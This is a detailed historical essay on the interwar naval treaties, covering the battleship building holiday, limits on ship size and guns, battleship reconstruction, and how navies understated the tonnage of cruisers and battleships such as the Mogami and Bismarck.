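Comando Supremo's *Italy and the Washington Naval Treaty* attributes the exception to the lower military value of the ships France and Italy already had. The treaty's figures support this. Neither country had any post-Jutland capital ships, while the other three powers would each have two or three. Italy retained ten ships on paper, but four were old 12,600-ton battleships and one was the raised hull of the *Leonardo da Vinci*, which had sunk after an explosion at Taranto. Three of the French ships were so outdated that the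 replacement table did not count them.

Without the exception, the ten-year bar would have frozen the French and Italian fleets as the war had left them. An early start also gave both countries something in return for a ceiling one-third of Britain's. The French resented that ceiling. *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic* describes the conference as a series of humiliations for the French delegation, beginning with the seating plan, which put the prime minister, Aristide Briand, among the British dominions. When France ratified the treaty in 1923, it declared that the tonnage ratios did not express the relative importance of each power's maritime interests.

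Both countries also reserved the right to use their allotted tonnage as they saw fit, provided that no ship exceeded 35,000 tons and the total stayed within the ceiling, so they could build a larger number of smaller battleships. Italy's table, at ibiblio, lists 45,000 tons for 1932 and 25,000 for 1933, and neither figure matches a single 35,000-ton ship.

Neither country built anything under these rights in the 1920s. In March 1929 a newspaper in the Papers Past archive reported that Italy had not laid down either of its two ships. Italy had just lost the *Dante Alighieri* from its fleet, which left it with four modern battleships, and according to the paper it was unlikely to build more.

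#### Ships lost by accident

Any power that lost a capital ship by accident could start building a replacement immediately, whatever the age of the lost ship and even during the holiday. The treaty does not give a reason for this exception, but it may have been meant to reassure governments that feared such a loss and would otherwise have had less reason to accept a small fleet. Japan had ten capital ships, so it could have lost a tenth of them in a single magazine explosion or grounding, and without the exception it might have waited a decade to replace the ship.

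When a navy replaced a lost ship under this clause, its regular replacement programme counted as "advanced to that extent", so the new ship took the place of one it could have laid down later. The navy still gained a little, since it received a modern ship early in exchange for an old one.

France could have used the clause almost at once. On 26 August 1922, six months after the signing, its battleship *France* struck an uncharted rock and sank, as Haze Gray's *World Battleships List* records. The ship was eight years old. warshipsresearch's *French navy not replacing lost battleship France* (2017) reproduces a 1923 report from a Dutch naval magazine, which cited German news that the French would not replace the ship and were expected to build smaller ones instead. The treaty's table still listed the *France* for scrapping in 1932.

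### The extension of 1930

The Washington treaty provided for a conference on technical developments eight years after it came into force, which would have been in the late summer of 1931, just before the holiday was due to end. The powers met earlier, in London, and signed a new treaty in April 1930, about nine months before the first year of scheduled building.

In Article 1 of the new treaty, reproduced in full in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the parties agreed "not to exercise their rights" to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936 inclusive. The article preserved the right to replace ships lost by accident. It also let France and Italy build the tonnage they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929.

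The Washington tables show how much building this postponed. Between 1931 and 1936 the United States and Britain would have laid down ten battleships each and Japan six. France and Italy would each have begun another 105,000 tons. The total comes to 1,120,000 tons, more than twice the ceiling for the whole American battle fleet.

Legally, though, the extension only postponed the ships. Under Article 2, a power that delayed replacing a ship kept its right to do so, and it could keep the old ship until then, even if the Washington table had marked it for scrapping. A government that accepted the extension delayed its building without losing any tonnage. This must have made the clause easier to sign, but it also left a large backlog of permitted building for when the extension ran out.

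Article 2 also made a permanent cut by naming nine ships that the three largest navies had to give up. The tonnages here come from the lists in the Washington treaty.

| Power | Ships given up | Number of ships | Tonnage left | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | *Florida*, *Utah*, and either *Arkansas* or *Wyoming* | 18 to 15 | 456,200 | 13% |
| Britain | *Benbow*, *Iron Duke*, *Marlborough*, *Emperor of India*, *Tiger* | 20 to 15 | 430,450 | 23% |
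| Japan | *Hiei* | 10 to 9 | 273,820 | 9% |

These were almost exactly the ships listed first for scrapping in the Washington schedule. Under it, they would have left service in 1934 and 1935 as new battleships arrived. The London negotiators kept the scrapping but left out the new ships, so the three fleets reached fifteen, fifteen and nine ships several years early, without replacements.

The cut improved Japan's relative position. Its capital-ship tonnage went from 57 to 60 per cent of America's and from 54 to 64 per cent of Britain's, so it reached the Washington ratio with the United States without the twelve-year building programme meant to achieve it. Tonnage is a crude measure, but gun power gives a similar result. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* estimates that American firepower in the early 1930s, by weight of shell, was 173 per cent of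 Japan's, which puts Japan's at about 58 per cent of America's. It concludes that the US Navy had arguably lost a little ground to Japan.

Each of the three navies could keep one of its condemned ships for training: Britain the *Iron Duke*, Japan the *Hiei*, and the United States either of two candidates. The owner had to remove the conning tower, most of the side armour, and enough boilers to limit the ship to eighteen knots, but could leave three turrets and their guns in place. These terms were much milder than the Washington scrapping rules, and the changes were reversible. Japan later rebuilt the *Hiei* as a fighting battleship and used it in the Second World War.

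### A longer life for battleships

The second London treaty, of March 1936, raised the age at which a capital ship became "over-age" from twenty years to twenty-six (the text is in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). The new age matched the delay that the extended building holiday had already caused. Under the original schedule, a battleship completed in 1914 could have been replaced in 1934. Once the first permitted keel-laying moved from 1931 to 1937, the replacement could not be completed until about 1940, when the old ship would be twenty-six.

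This did little to restrain building further. The 1922 age limit worked because each navy had a fixed total tonnage and could build only replacements. The 1936 treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage, so a navy could lay down a new ship without retiring an old one. Age then mattered chiefly when a ship was lost by accident. If the lost ship was not yet over-age, its owner could begin a replacement as soon as it had sent the particulars to the other parties, without the usual four-month wait.

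### What the five navies laid down

The next table compares the capital ships that the Washington schedule allowed from 1922 to 1936 with those the five navies laid down. It leaves out the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*, which American yards had begun before the conference.

| Power | Allowed by the 1922 tables | Laid down | Ships and years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 ships | 0 | none |
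| British Empire | 12 ships | 2 | *Nelson*, *Rodney* (1922) |
| Japan | 6 ships | 0 | none |
| France | 175,000 tons | 4 | *Dunkerque* (1932), *Strasbourg* (1934), *Richelieu* (1935), *Jean Bart* (1936) |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | 2 | *Littorio*, *Vittorio Veneto* (1934) |

The five powers began about a fifth of the building that the original schedule allowed them, measured by declared tonnage. After the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, none of them laid down a capital ship for almost exactly ten years, until France began the *Dunkerque* in the last days of 1932. The United States, Britain and Japan kept the holiday to the end of 1936. Germany, which was not a party to the treaty, laid down three small armoured ships with 11-inch guns between 1929 and 1932, and France built the *Dunkerque* in response.

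The French ships tested the legal limits of the exception. In March 1935 the MP Geoffrey Mander asked in the House of Commons whether Britain would protest against French plans for a 35,000-ton battleship (Hansard (1935)). He said France had already laid down 53,000 tons, so the new ship would bring its total to 88,000, while the 1930 treaty allowed it to build only the 70,000 tons due in 1927 and 1929. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Bolton Eyres Monsell, replied that Britain would not protest, because France had signed the 1930 treaty but never ratified it. France was therefore bound only by the Washington limits, which allowed it 175,000 tons to use as it chose.

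He was right about the law, and his answer shows a weakness in the extension. Of the eight capital ships begun in these fifteen years, two (the *Richelieu* and the *Jean Bart*) exceeded what the 1930 treaty would have allowed, and both belonged to France, which had never accepted it. The three governments that had ratified the treaty laid down no capital ships while it was in force.

The amount of building the holiday prevented is harder to estimate. The treaties allowed France and Italy to start battleships from 1927, but France waited almost six years and Italy more than seven. A shortage of money and a preference for smaller ships were evidently enough to keep a navy from building battleships, and they may also explain some of the American, British and Japanese restraint. But the comparison is weakest for the United States, which had fifteen capital ships under construction when the conference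 opened and could afford to finish them.

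## Limits on the size and guns of new and rebuilt battleships

Every capital ship that the five navies laid down between 1922 and 1936 had to meet two limits, however much tonnage its owner had left. The treaty text in Harding and Hughes limits standard displacement to 35,000 tons (Article V) and gun calibre to 16 inches (Article VI).

Article V applied only to ships that a power built or acquired from then on, so Britain could keep the 41,200-ton *Hood*. It also covered ships that yards in the five countries built for other customers, which stopped a foreign navy from ordering a 45,000-ton battleship in Britain or America. Article VI applied to every capital ship, old or new. Neither article limited the number of guns, armour thickness, speed or range.

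### Why a cap on total tonnage was not enough

The treaty limited the tonnage of each ship as well as each navy's total. With only the limit on total tonnage, the United States could have divided its 525,000 tons into ten ships of 52,500 tons instead of fifteen of 35,000, and the ten larger ships might well have beaten the fifteen smaller ones.

Part of the reason is that a ship's weight grows with the cube of its length, while the area that armour has to cover grows only with the square. If two ships have the same shape and devote the same share of their weight to armour, the larger one can have thicker plates, about 14 per cent thicker at 52,500 tons than at 35,000. The larger ship could also carry heavier guns. If those guns could pierce an opponent's armour at a range where its own armour still kept shells out, its advantage would be far out of proportion to its extra tonnage.

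Large ships had drawbacks too. A fleet of ten large ships could be in fewer places than a fleet of fifteen smaller ones, and one torpedo would put a larger share of it out of action. Even so, a navy that built 50,000-ton ships would have made its rivals' ships look obsolete, and the rivals would have wanted to follow. With a cap on total tonnage alone, the powers could have kept to their ratios and still competed to build larger ships.

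Displacement was a good thing to limit because everything in a warship adds to it. A designer who wanted thicker armour had to take the weight from the guns, the engines or the hull, so one limit restrained all of them and left each navy free to choose its own balance. Displacement was also easier to check from outside than armour or speed, because other governments could estimate it from the ship's length, beam and draught, which the treaty required its owner to report.

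Without a separate gun limit, a 35,000-ton ship could have carried a few 18-inch guns, and rivals would then have needed more armour, and eventually larger ships, to resist them. Calibre was also slow to change, since a larger gun usually needed a new turret.

Both limits were close to the tonnage and gun calibre of the largest ships the Americans and Japanese had in 1921. The *Maryland* and the *Nagato* carried 16-inch guns, and the treaty lists them at 32,600 and 33,800 tons. The Japanese guns actually had a bore of 410 millimetres, slightly more than the 406 allowed by Article VI.

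### What standard displacement left out

Somogyi and Blanton trace the exclusion of fuel and reserve feed water to the Americans, who objected to any measure of displacement that included part of the fuel. An American battleship had to be able to cross the Pacific, whereas an Italian one might never leave the Mediterranean. If both had to fit their fuel within the same limit, the American ship would have had less weight left for guns and armour. Other accounts credit the British, who made the same argument about the distances within their empire.

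The fuel and water excluded from standard displacement could weigh thousands of tons. The *North Carolina*, an American battleship laid down in 1937, had a standard displacement of 36,600 tons in 1942 and displaced 44,800 tons fully loaded. Much of the difference was fuel and water. It could steam 17,450 nautical miles at 15 knots. The *Nelson*, which displaced only about 4,000 tons more at full load than at standard, had a designed range of 7,000 miles at 16 knots.

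Fuel still constrained the design. Tanks took up space, and the larger hull needed to hold them weighed more. A fully fuelled ship also sat deeper in the water, which put part of its side armour below the surface.

Designers also used liquids for protection. A torpedo's explosion drives gas and fragments of plating into the ship, so designers divided the space behind the outer hull into several compartments. An empty compartment gave the gas room to expand. Behind it, a compartment full of oil or water slowed the fragments and spread the shock, and an inner bulkhead kept out the flooding.

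The *Nelson* had an empty compartment, a water-filled one and a 1.5-inch bulkhead, with a total depth of 12 feet. The *North Carolina* had five compartments, two of them filled with liquid, and a depth of 18.5 feet. The designers expected the British system to withstand about 750 pounds of TNT and the American one 700.

The treaty clearly excluded the liquid from a ship's weight when it was fuel oil. The water in the *Nelson* was more doubtful, because it was neither fuel nor reserve feed water and the ship would carry it in war. The British left it out of the ship's treaty weight anyway. One treaty dodge that Somogyi and Blanton discuss was to keep such compartments dry most of the time so that the water did not have to count.

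Even the items that counted toward a ship's treaty weight were open to interpretation. In January 1931 Commander Carlyon Bellairs, an MP, asked what "fully manned" meant. The Admiralty answered that it meant manned for war service, and that it had no reason to think other powers disagreed (Hansard, 1931). But it did not know whether other navies allowed for the same number of rounds, or the same weight per round. American designers used this freedom in 1935, when they gave a planned battleship storage for extra shells and left those shells out of its treaty weight.

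The 27,500 tons listed for the *Queen Elizabeth* and the 33,300 tons listed for the *Nelson* are on different scales, because pre-war ships were listed under old national ratings. In March 1929 Sir Cyril Cobb suggested in Parliament that the new measure would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of the pre-war ships (Hansard, 1929).

### The trade between guns, armour and speed

Before the conference, the Admiralty had designed a 48,500-ton battleship, the N3. It would have had nine 18-inch guns, a speed of 23 knots and a belt, or strip of side armour, up to 15 inches thick. The *Nelson* drew on this design and on the cancelled battlecruisers. It had the same speed and number of guns as the N3, but with 16-inch guns, a 14-inch belt and a thinner deck. A 16-inch shell weighs 70 per cent as much as an 18-inch shell of the same shape, and the *Nelson* weighed 69 per cent as much as the N3.

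To fit even this much into the limit, the designers put all three turrets in front of the bridge, which shortened the part of the ship that needed heavy armour. They sloped the belt by 18 degrees so that shells would strike it at a less direct angle, and left the ends of the ship almost unprotected. They saved more weight with aluminium fittings and fir decking, although the navy later replaced the fir with teak for fear of blast damage from the guns. Their largest sacrifice was engine power. The *Nelson* had two propellers, while every earlier British battleship since 1906 had four.

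American designers had the same problem in 1935, as the end of the holiday approached, and the navy considered about fifty versions. An early design had nine 14-inch guns and a speed of 30 knots on 32,150 tons. Designs with twelve 14-inch or eight 16-inch guns and slightly higher speed weighed more than 36,000 tons. Designs that combined high speed, 16-inch guns and armour that could resist 16-inch shells also exceeded the limit.

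A set of designs from 1936 shows the choices most clearly. All were meant to displace 35,000 tons.

| Version | 14-inch guns | Thickness of belt | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XVI | 12 | 11.2 inches | 27 knots |
| Longer hull | 11 | 10.1 inches | higher |
| Longer hull, thicker belt | 10 | 13.5 inches | higher |
| XVI-C | 9 | 13.6 inches | about 30 knots |

Removing one gun from the longer version allowed 3.4 inches more side armour, and removing another mainly allowed more speed. The General Board preferred XVI-C because it could fight alongside the old battleships or operate with faster ships. Admiral Joseph Reeves, who had helped develop American carrier tactics, thought it was too slow to keep up with 33-knot carriers and too weakly armed to justify its cost. Admiral William Standley, the Chief of Naval Operations, sided with Reeves and chose an improved XVI with twelve guns.

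This design became the *North Carolina*. In July 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt replaced its twelve 14-inch guns with nine 16-inch ones. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* explains that he could do so because the 14-inch limit in the London treaty of 1936 had not taken effect. The change came too late to redesign the armour, which was designed to resist 14-inch shells.

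### How much better a ship became under the same cap

The *Nelson* and the *North Carolina* had the same number and calibre of main guns, and their navies designed them to the same tonnage limit fifteen years apart.

| | *Nelson* | *North Carolina* |
|---|---|---|
| Laid down | 1922 | 1937 |
| Entered service | 1927 | 1941 |
| Standard displacement | 33,300 tons | 36,600 tons in 1942 |
| Main guns | nine 16-inch | nine 16-inch |
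| Armour-piercing shell | 2,048 pounds | 2,700 pounds |
| Belt | 13 to 14 inches | 12 inches |
| Main armoured deck | 3.75 to 6.25 inches | 5 inches |
| Engine power | 45,000 horsepower | 121,000 horsepower |
| Steam pressure | 250 pounds per square inch | 575 pounds per square inch |
| Speed | 23 knots | 28 knots |

The *North Carolina* was five knots faster than the *Nelson*, which took 2.7 times the engine power. The *Nelson*'s machinery weighed roughly 2,500 tons. At the same weight per horsepower, the *North Carolina*'s would have weighed about 6,700 tons, almost a fifth of the treaty limit. Higher steam pressures and temperatures let the Americans get that power from much lighter machinery.

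The shell was almost a third heavier, although the calibre had not changed. Article VI limited only the width of the bore, so the navy's Bureau of Ordnance could design a longer and heavier shell without breaking it. As designers improved other parts of the weapon, calibre became a less reliable guide to its power.

Protection did not improve in the same way, since the *North Carolina* had a thinner belt than the *Nelson* and was designed for similar resistance to torpedoes. But its smaller guns were better. Its twenty 5-inch guns could fire at both ships and aircraft, while the *Nelson* carried twelve 6-inch guns for ships and six 4.7-inch guns for aircraft.

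Some of the American ship's advantage came from weight. The British had been so careful that the *Nelson* finished about 1,700 tons under the limit, while the *North Carolina* was 1,600 tons over it in 1942, when the limit no longer applied. This made the American ship about 10 per cent heavier. The navy could have improved it further by welding the whole structure instead of about 30 per cent of it, which might have saved a tenth of the structural weight, but rejected this because it would have cost more and taken longer. The cap prevented a return to 48,000-ton designs but did not stop a new ship from being considerably more capable than an old one of similar size.

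### What a navy could do to its old ships

The holiday kept old battleships in service, so the powers also needed rules for rebuilding them. The treaty allowed them to rebuild a retained capital ship only to defend it against air and submarine attack. They could thicken the deck or add bulges, compartments on the outside of the hull that make a torpedo explode farther from the ship's vital parts. These additions could not increase displacement by more than 3,000 tons, or about 11 per cent for a ship of 27,500 tons.

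The same clause prohibited changes to the side armour and to the "calibre, number or general type of mounting" of the main guns. But France and Italy could, within the 3,000 tons, strengthen their ships' armour and increase the calibre of the guns up to 16 inches. Britain could also finish the armour work it had suspended on the battlecruiser *Renown*.

Protection against aircraft was hard to separate from protection against battleships. A shell fired from long range falls steeply and hits the deck, so armour that stops a bomb can also stop a shell. Somogyi and Blanton think the delegates did not realise this. The United States stretched the allowance further by applying it to the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, two battlecruisers it converted into carriers. It listed each ship at the treaty maximum of 33,000 tons, although each displaced 36,000.

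The clause did not mention engines, boilers, fire-control instruments or maximum gun elevation. Changes to any of these could alter a ship's fighting strength, and gun elevation soon caused an argument.

### The dispute over gun elevation

A gun's range increases as its barrel is raised, up to an angle of about 45 degrees. Without air resistance, range is proportional to the sine of twice the angle, so raising the barrel from 15 to 30 degrees would increase the range by 73 per cent. In air the gain is smaller but still large.

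Thirteen of the eighteen American battleships could raise their guns only to 15 degrees. Captain Schofield (1923), in *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy*, put the guns' range at about 20,000 yards. He told the Army War College that aircraft could now observe where shells landed, which made firing beyond 30,000 yards practical. An enemy with longer-ranged guns could therefore hit these ships before they were close enough to fire back.

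The Navy Department wanted to alter all thirteen, and Hughes helped its case by wrongly claiming that Britain had already raised the elevation of guns on many of its own ships. The New Zealand Herald (1923) reported that in March 1923 the British government assured him it had not changed the elevation on any capital ship since that ship entered service. Hughes explained that he had relied on information from the Navy Department. The rumour persisted, and the Wairarapa Daily Times' *British Navy* (1928) reported that the American government had to deny it again almost five years later.

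By April 1923 the Navy and State Departments were openly at odds. Papers Past's *Gun Elevations* reports that Hughes did not argue that the treaty prohibited the work on gun elevation, but he thought that other countries would copy it and that this would violate the spirit of the agreement. Congress had already appropriated $6.5 million. Another cable in Papers Past described the difference in range as real but greatly exaggerated, and left Congress to decide whether to spend the money.

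Britain was slow to object. Bellairs told the House of Commons in May 1923 that the United States and Japan had both voted large sums for higher gun elevation, but Hansard (1923) records that the government planned no protest. Hansard (1924) records that by July 1924 the government had complained to the United States and was complaining to Japan that such work would break the treaty. Bellairs had asked about both gun elevation and work to increase a ship's cruising range, and the minister said yes without separating the two.

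The disagreement was over the treaty phrase "type of mounting". Britain considered a turret altered to raise its guns higher to be no longer the mounting that the treaty had frozen. Hughes considered the alteration minor and lawful. In a January 1925 letter to Congress, summarised in Papers Past's *Divergent Opinion*, he added that Japan shared the American view. Japan had its own plans for modernising ships, which may have influenced its reading. The treaty provided no court or commission to settle the dispute.

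Politics made a calm assessment harder. A British commentary in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Great Britain* (1924) discussed the American campaign for modernisation. Theodore Roosevelt Jr. had rated the British, American and Japanese fleets at 5-4-3 in fighting strength, but the commentator thought most Americans believed a Mr Shearer, who put the ratio at 5-1-3. The commentator also doubted that the Americans could modernise their ships effectively without breaking the treaty.

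President Calvin Coolidge, Harding's successor, opposed the work whether or not it was legal. In *Excerpts of the President's News Conference* (1925), he argued that arms limitation depended more on public support than on the treaty's wording. If the government weakened that support, he warned, "you will begin to dig down under the treaties". He did not consider $8 million, his figure for the cost, a large sum, but the work would take years and he expected the ships to be obsolete soon afterwards.

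Papers Past's *The American Navy* reports that Navy Secretary Curtis Wilbur admitted to Congress that American battleships were slower than British ones and that the British could outrange them. But he declined to recommend the expense because of the administration's economy policy. Representative Fred Britten then put off his bill to fund the work until the next Congress, according to the National Library of New Zealand.

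At the Geneva conference of 1927, Britain proposed extending the life of battleships from twenty to twenty-six years. The United States would have had to keep its thirteen short-ranged ships for six more years, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927) presented as a reason to reject the idea.

The American navy eventually got most of what it wanted. Between 1927 and 1934 it raised the maximum gun elevation to 30 degrees on seven of the thirteen ships as part of larger rebuilds. Britain, despite its earlier objections, began similar work on the *Warspite* in 1934. Somogyi and Blanton say that the Americans originally read the treaty as a ban and the British disagreed, but the statements from 1924 and 1925 show the reverse.

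### Rebuilding for speed and larger guns

In the 1930s several navies did much more to their existing battleships than add deck armor and bulges. The next table compares four battleships of similar age as first built and after reconstruction.

| Ship | Completed | Main rebuild | Main guns | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nevada* (United States) | 1916 | 1927–30 | ten 14-inch, elevation raised from 15 to 30 degrees | about 20 knots, little changed |
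| *Conte di Cavour* (Italy) | 1915 | 1933–37 | thirteen 12-inch, replaced by ten 12.6-inch | from about 21 to 27 knots |
| *Haruna* (Japan) | 1915 | 1933–35 | eight 14-inch, elevation raised | from 27 to 30 knots |
| *Warspite* (Britain) | 1915 | 1934–37 | eight 15-inch, elevation raised from 20 to 30 degrees | about 24 knots, little changed |

Italy rebuilt the *Conte di Cavour* and its sister ship *Giulio Cesare*, then began the same work on two similar ships in 1937. Yards removed the middle turret, bored out the remaining guns, lengthened the bow and installed new engines. Italy had an explicit right to increase the guns' calibre, but its right to make the other changes is less clear, because the exception did not mention the number of guns and the main clause allowed reconstruction only for defence against aircraft and submarines.

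A full salvo from the larger guns weighed about 11 per cent less than before, because there were three fewer guns. This estimate assumes that shell weight scales with the cube of the calibre, which makes each new shell about 16 per cent heavier than the old one. Italy gained better penetration and, above all, six knots of speed.

Japan had no such exception. It had already rebuilt the *Haruna* in the 1920s, adding deck armour and bulges that made the ship slower. In the second rebuild the yard lengthened the stern and more than doubled the original engine power. The *Kirishima* and the *Kongō* followed. All three were then fast enough to escort fast carriers. At about 32,000 tons, each was some 4,500 tons heavier than its listed figure, although the difference in measurement makes it hard to say exactly how far Japan had exceeded the 3,000-ton allowance.

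All these navies treated new engines as permissible. Read strictly, the clause does not support this, because speed does not protect a ship against air or submarine attack in the way that bulges and deck plates do. A navy could reply that worn-out boilers needed replacing and that modern ones were lighter and more powerful anyway. The treaty had no test for separating maintenance from improvement.

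### The disarming and return of the *Hiei*

Under the 1930 treaty, Japan converted the *Hiei*, a ship of the same class as the *Haruna*, into a training ship, removing one of its four turrets and most of its side armour. According to the terms given by NavWeaps, Japan had eighteen months after the treaty came into force to begin disarming the ship, six months longer than Britain and the United States had for theirs. Japan could keep ammunition on board for target practice.

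The treaty also required a weaker promise for training ships than for target ships. A government that kept a ship as a target undertook "not to recondition it for warlike service", while one that kept a training ship promised only not to use it "for any combatant purpose". Neither promise was meant to outlast the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

Japan began rebuilding the *Hiei* around that time and finished in January 1940. Workers restored the missing turret and side armour, and fitted engines that gave it the same 30-knot speed as its sisters. They also built a new bridge tower as a trial for the much larger battleship *Yamato*.

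Restoring the *Hiei* took about three years, not much less than the three and a half that American yards needed to build the *North Carolina*. The treaty had therefore made the ship's return slow and visible. But Japan still had the hull and most of the main guns, so it needed much less new steel, armour and ordnance than for a new battleship.

### Rebuilt ships against new ones

The *Warspite*'s reconstruction cost about £2.4 million, roughly a third of the price of the *Nelson*. It gave the ship longer-ranged guns, better deck armour and more efficient engines, but not a thicker belt or the speed of a fast battleship. Reconstruction was good value for a navy that could not lay down a new ship, and it made keeping old ships less of a disadvantage, but their original hulls, side armour and guns still limited how much they could be improved.

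Italy's *Littorio*, a new battleship laid down in 1934, carried nine 15-inch guns. Assuming shell weight scales with the cube of the calibre, its salvo was about 50% heavier than that of the rebuilt *Conte di Cavour*. *Littorio* also had much heavier armour, but the two ships were only a few knots apart in speed. Rebuilding had therefore closed most of the gap in speed but much less of the gap in guns and armour.

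In November 1942, the new battleship *Washington* fought the rebuilt *Kirishima* at short range at night off Guadalcanal. The *Washington*, a sister of the *North Carolina* that had taken the name of the hull sunk in 1924, aimed its guns by radar and damaged the *Kirishima* so badly that it sank. The *Kirishima*'s armour belt was still only 8 inches thick because Japan had rebuilt the ship under rules that prohibited a thicker one. But the *Washington*'s own 12-inch belt would probably not have stopped a 16-inch shell at that range either.

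## How compliance was declared, watched and falsified

The limits on tonnage and guns rested on figures that each navy declared for its own ships. The five powers at Washington relied on these figures and on whatever their own people could find out, because no naval treaty of the period let a foreign officer enter a dockyard, measure a hull or check the thickness of its armour. The Allies did send inspectors into Germany after 1919, but Germany had lost the war and could not refuse them.

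Some agreements of the time required even less. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), Greece and Turkey agreed in 1930 only to give six months' notice before ordering or laying down a warship. Turkey and the Soviet Union did the same in 1931. Their fleets and coastlines differed too much for anyone to work out a ratio.

### What each power had to report

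The 1922 text in Harding and Hughes required a short list of facts about each replacement ship. The 1936 treaty, in the copy at NavWeaps, required a longer list and set deadlines.

| | 1922 treaty | 1936 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ships covered | Capital ships and aircraft carriers | Also cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
| Plans | Names of the ships to be replaced; date of government authorisation | Annual programme by the end of April, with the number of ships of each type and the largest gun on each |
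| Design | Standard displacement, length, beam and draught, with no minimum notice | The same, plus horsepower, speed, type of machinery and fuel, guns, torpedo tubes, mines and aircraft, at least four months before the keel |
| Keel | Date | Date |
| Completion | Date, displacement and dimensions | Date and all the design particulars, within a month |
| Later alterations | Nothing | Report every January |

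The 1922 list left out guns, although the treaty limited their calibre, and cruisers, which the treaty capped at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. A separate article required reports on any warship built for a country outside the treaty. Italy therefore had to report the displacement of the cruisers its yards built for Argentina in the late 1920s, but not of those built for its own navy. The 1930 treaty closed this gap for the powers it bound, which had to report the size and largest gun of a smaller warship within a month of laying it down.

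In 1936 the negotiators added a rule that a power could not lay a keel until four months after the others had received both its annual programme and the particulars of the ship. If it made an important change to the design during that time, the four months began again. Rivals could therefore adjust their own plans before construction began. After laying the keel, however, the power only had to report changes the following January.

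Neither list included armour. A foreign designer who knew a ship's guns, speed and horsepower could estimate how much of the declared weight was left for protection, but the estimate was accurate only if the declared weight was. The receiving governments also had to keep the particulars confidential until the owner published them, so journalists and members of parliament could not check them.

Even unverified figures were useful. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that the British Admiralty wanted the 1935 agreement with Germany partly to get concrete information about German shipbuilding. In every other case the agency examined, the push for arms control came from civilians.

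### What outsiders could see

A battleship under construction was hard to miss because its hull was more than 600 feet long and stood on a slipway or in a dock for a year or more, in one of the few yards that could build it. Naval attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad, visited yards when their hosts allowed it, attended launches and read the local press. After the launch, anyone who photographed the ship with a known landmark in view could estimate its length and beam and count its guns.

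Governments also read each other's diplomatic messages. Around 1930 the British codebreaking service was decrypting about 300 a month, including American, Japanese, Italian and French ones. But diplomats had little reason to telegraph details of a ship's weight, armour and machinery, which outsiders could not see.

Naval architects tried to work out the weight from the dimensions. Since 35 cubic feet of sea water weigh one long ton, the formula is:

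displacement in tons = length × beam × draught × block coefficient ÷ 35

A ship's block coefficient is the volume of its underwater hull divided by the volume of a rectangular box with the same length, beam and draught. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American recognition sheet for these Japanese cruisers, lists a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of 59 feet 9 inches, a mean draught of 14 feet 9 inches and an official displacement of 8,500 tons. These figures give a block coefficient of 0.54, which is ordinary for a fast cruiser, so a naval architect who checked Japan's arithmetic would have found nothing wrong with it.

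But the ships were far heavier than 8,500 tons, and Japan could hide this by understating the draught. Outsiders could check length and beam from a photograph, but draught changes with the load. If the hull at the waterline filled 70 per cent of a rectangle of the same length and beam, each extra foot of draught would mean about 750 more tons. An excess of 2,700 tons would make the ship sit three and a half feet deeper, and its 2,400 tons of fuel oil, which did not count as standard displacement, would add more than three feet. An observer who saw a *Mogami* low in the water could not tell whether it was overweight or had just refuelled.

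British constructors also checked declared tonnages by adding up the parts. They knew what guns, armour and engines weighed in their own ships, so they could judge whether the declared total left enough for a hull. When naval intelligence told the Director of Naval Construction in 1935 what Japan claimed for the *Mogami*, he replied, "They must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying." Japan had designed the ships to displace 9,500 tons, a thousand more than it declared. Even at that weight, they were too lightly built for their armament. Firing the guns cracked the welds in the hull, and the ships were top-heavy. Repairs and added bulges brought them to about 11,200 tons.

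The same office misjudged the *Bismarck*. Germany reported a wide beam and a shallow draught for its new battleship, and the Director of Naval Construction inferred that it was meant for use against Russia in the Baltic. Some senior officers agreed. This was reasonable because the Baltic is shallow, but a government understating a ship's weight would have reported much the same dimensions. The *Bismarck*'s excess weight made it sit roughly four feet deeper in the water than a 35,000-ton ship of the same length and beam. By early 1937 some naval intelligence officers thought Germany was probably lying about both displacement and draught.

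The estimates were slow to improve during the war. In October 1942 the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Atago Class* still gave Japan's figure of 9,850 tons for those cruisers, and its *Nachi Class* gave 10,000. For the *Mogami* class the Americans had rejected the official figure and estimated 14,000 tons, which was probably too high. They still listed the beam as just under 60 feet, although bulges had widened the ships to 67 feet several years earlier.

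### Declared and actual displacement

The table compares official standard displacements with the best later figures for actual displacement, which are rounded. Reference works differ by a few hundred tons, or by more than a thousand for the *Bismarck*.

| Ships | Laid down | Limit on each ship | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Myōkō* or *Nachi* class, Japanese cruisers | 1924–25 | 10,000 (1922 treaty) | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10% |
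| *Takao* or *Atago* class, Japanese cruisers | 1927–28 | 10,000 (1922 treaty) | 9,850 | 11,400 | 16% |
| *Mogami* class, Japanese cruisers | 1931–34 | 10,000 (1922 treaty) | 8,500 | 11,200 after repairs | 32% |
| *Trento* class, Italian cruisers | 1925 | 10,000 (1922 treaty) | 10,000 | 10,300 | 3% |
| *Gorizia*, Italian cruiser | 1930 | 10,000 (1922 treaty) | 10,000 | 11,700 | 17% |
| *Littorio*, Italian battleship | 1934 | 35,000 (1922 treaty) | 35,000 | 40,700 | 16% |
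| *Scharnhorst*, German battleship | 1935 | none; the 1935 agreement with Britain capped only totals | 26,000 | 32,000 | 23% |
| *Bismarck*, German battleship | 1936 | 35,000 (accepted in a second agreement with Britain, July 1937) | 35,000 | 42,600 | 22% |

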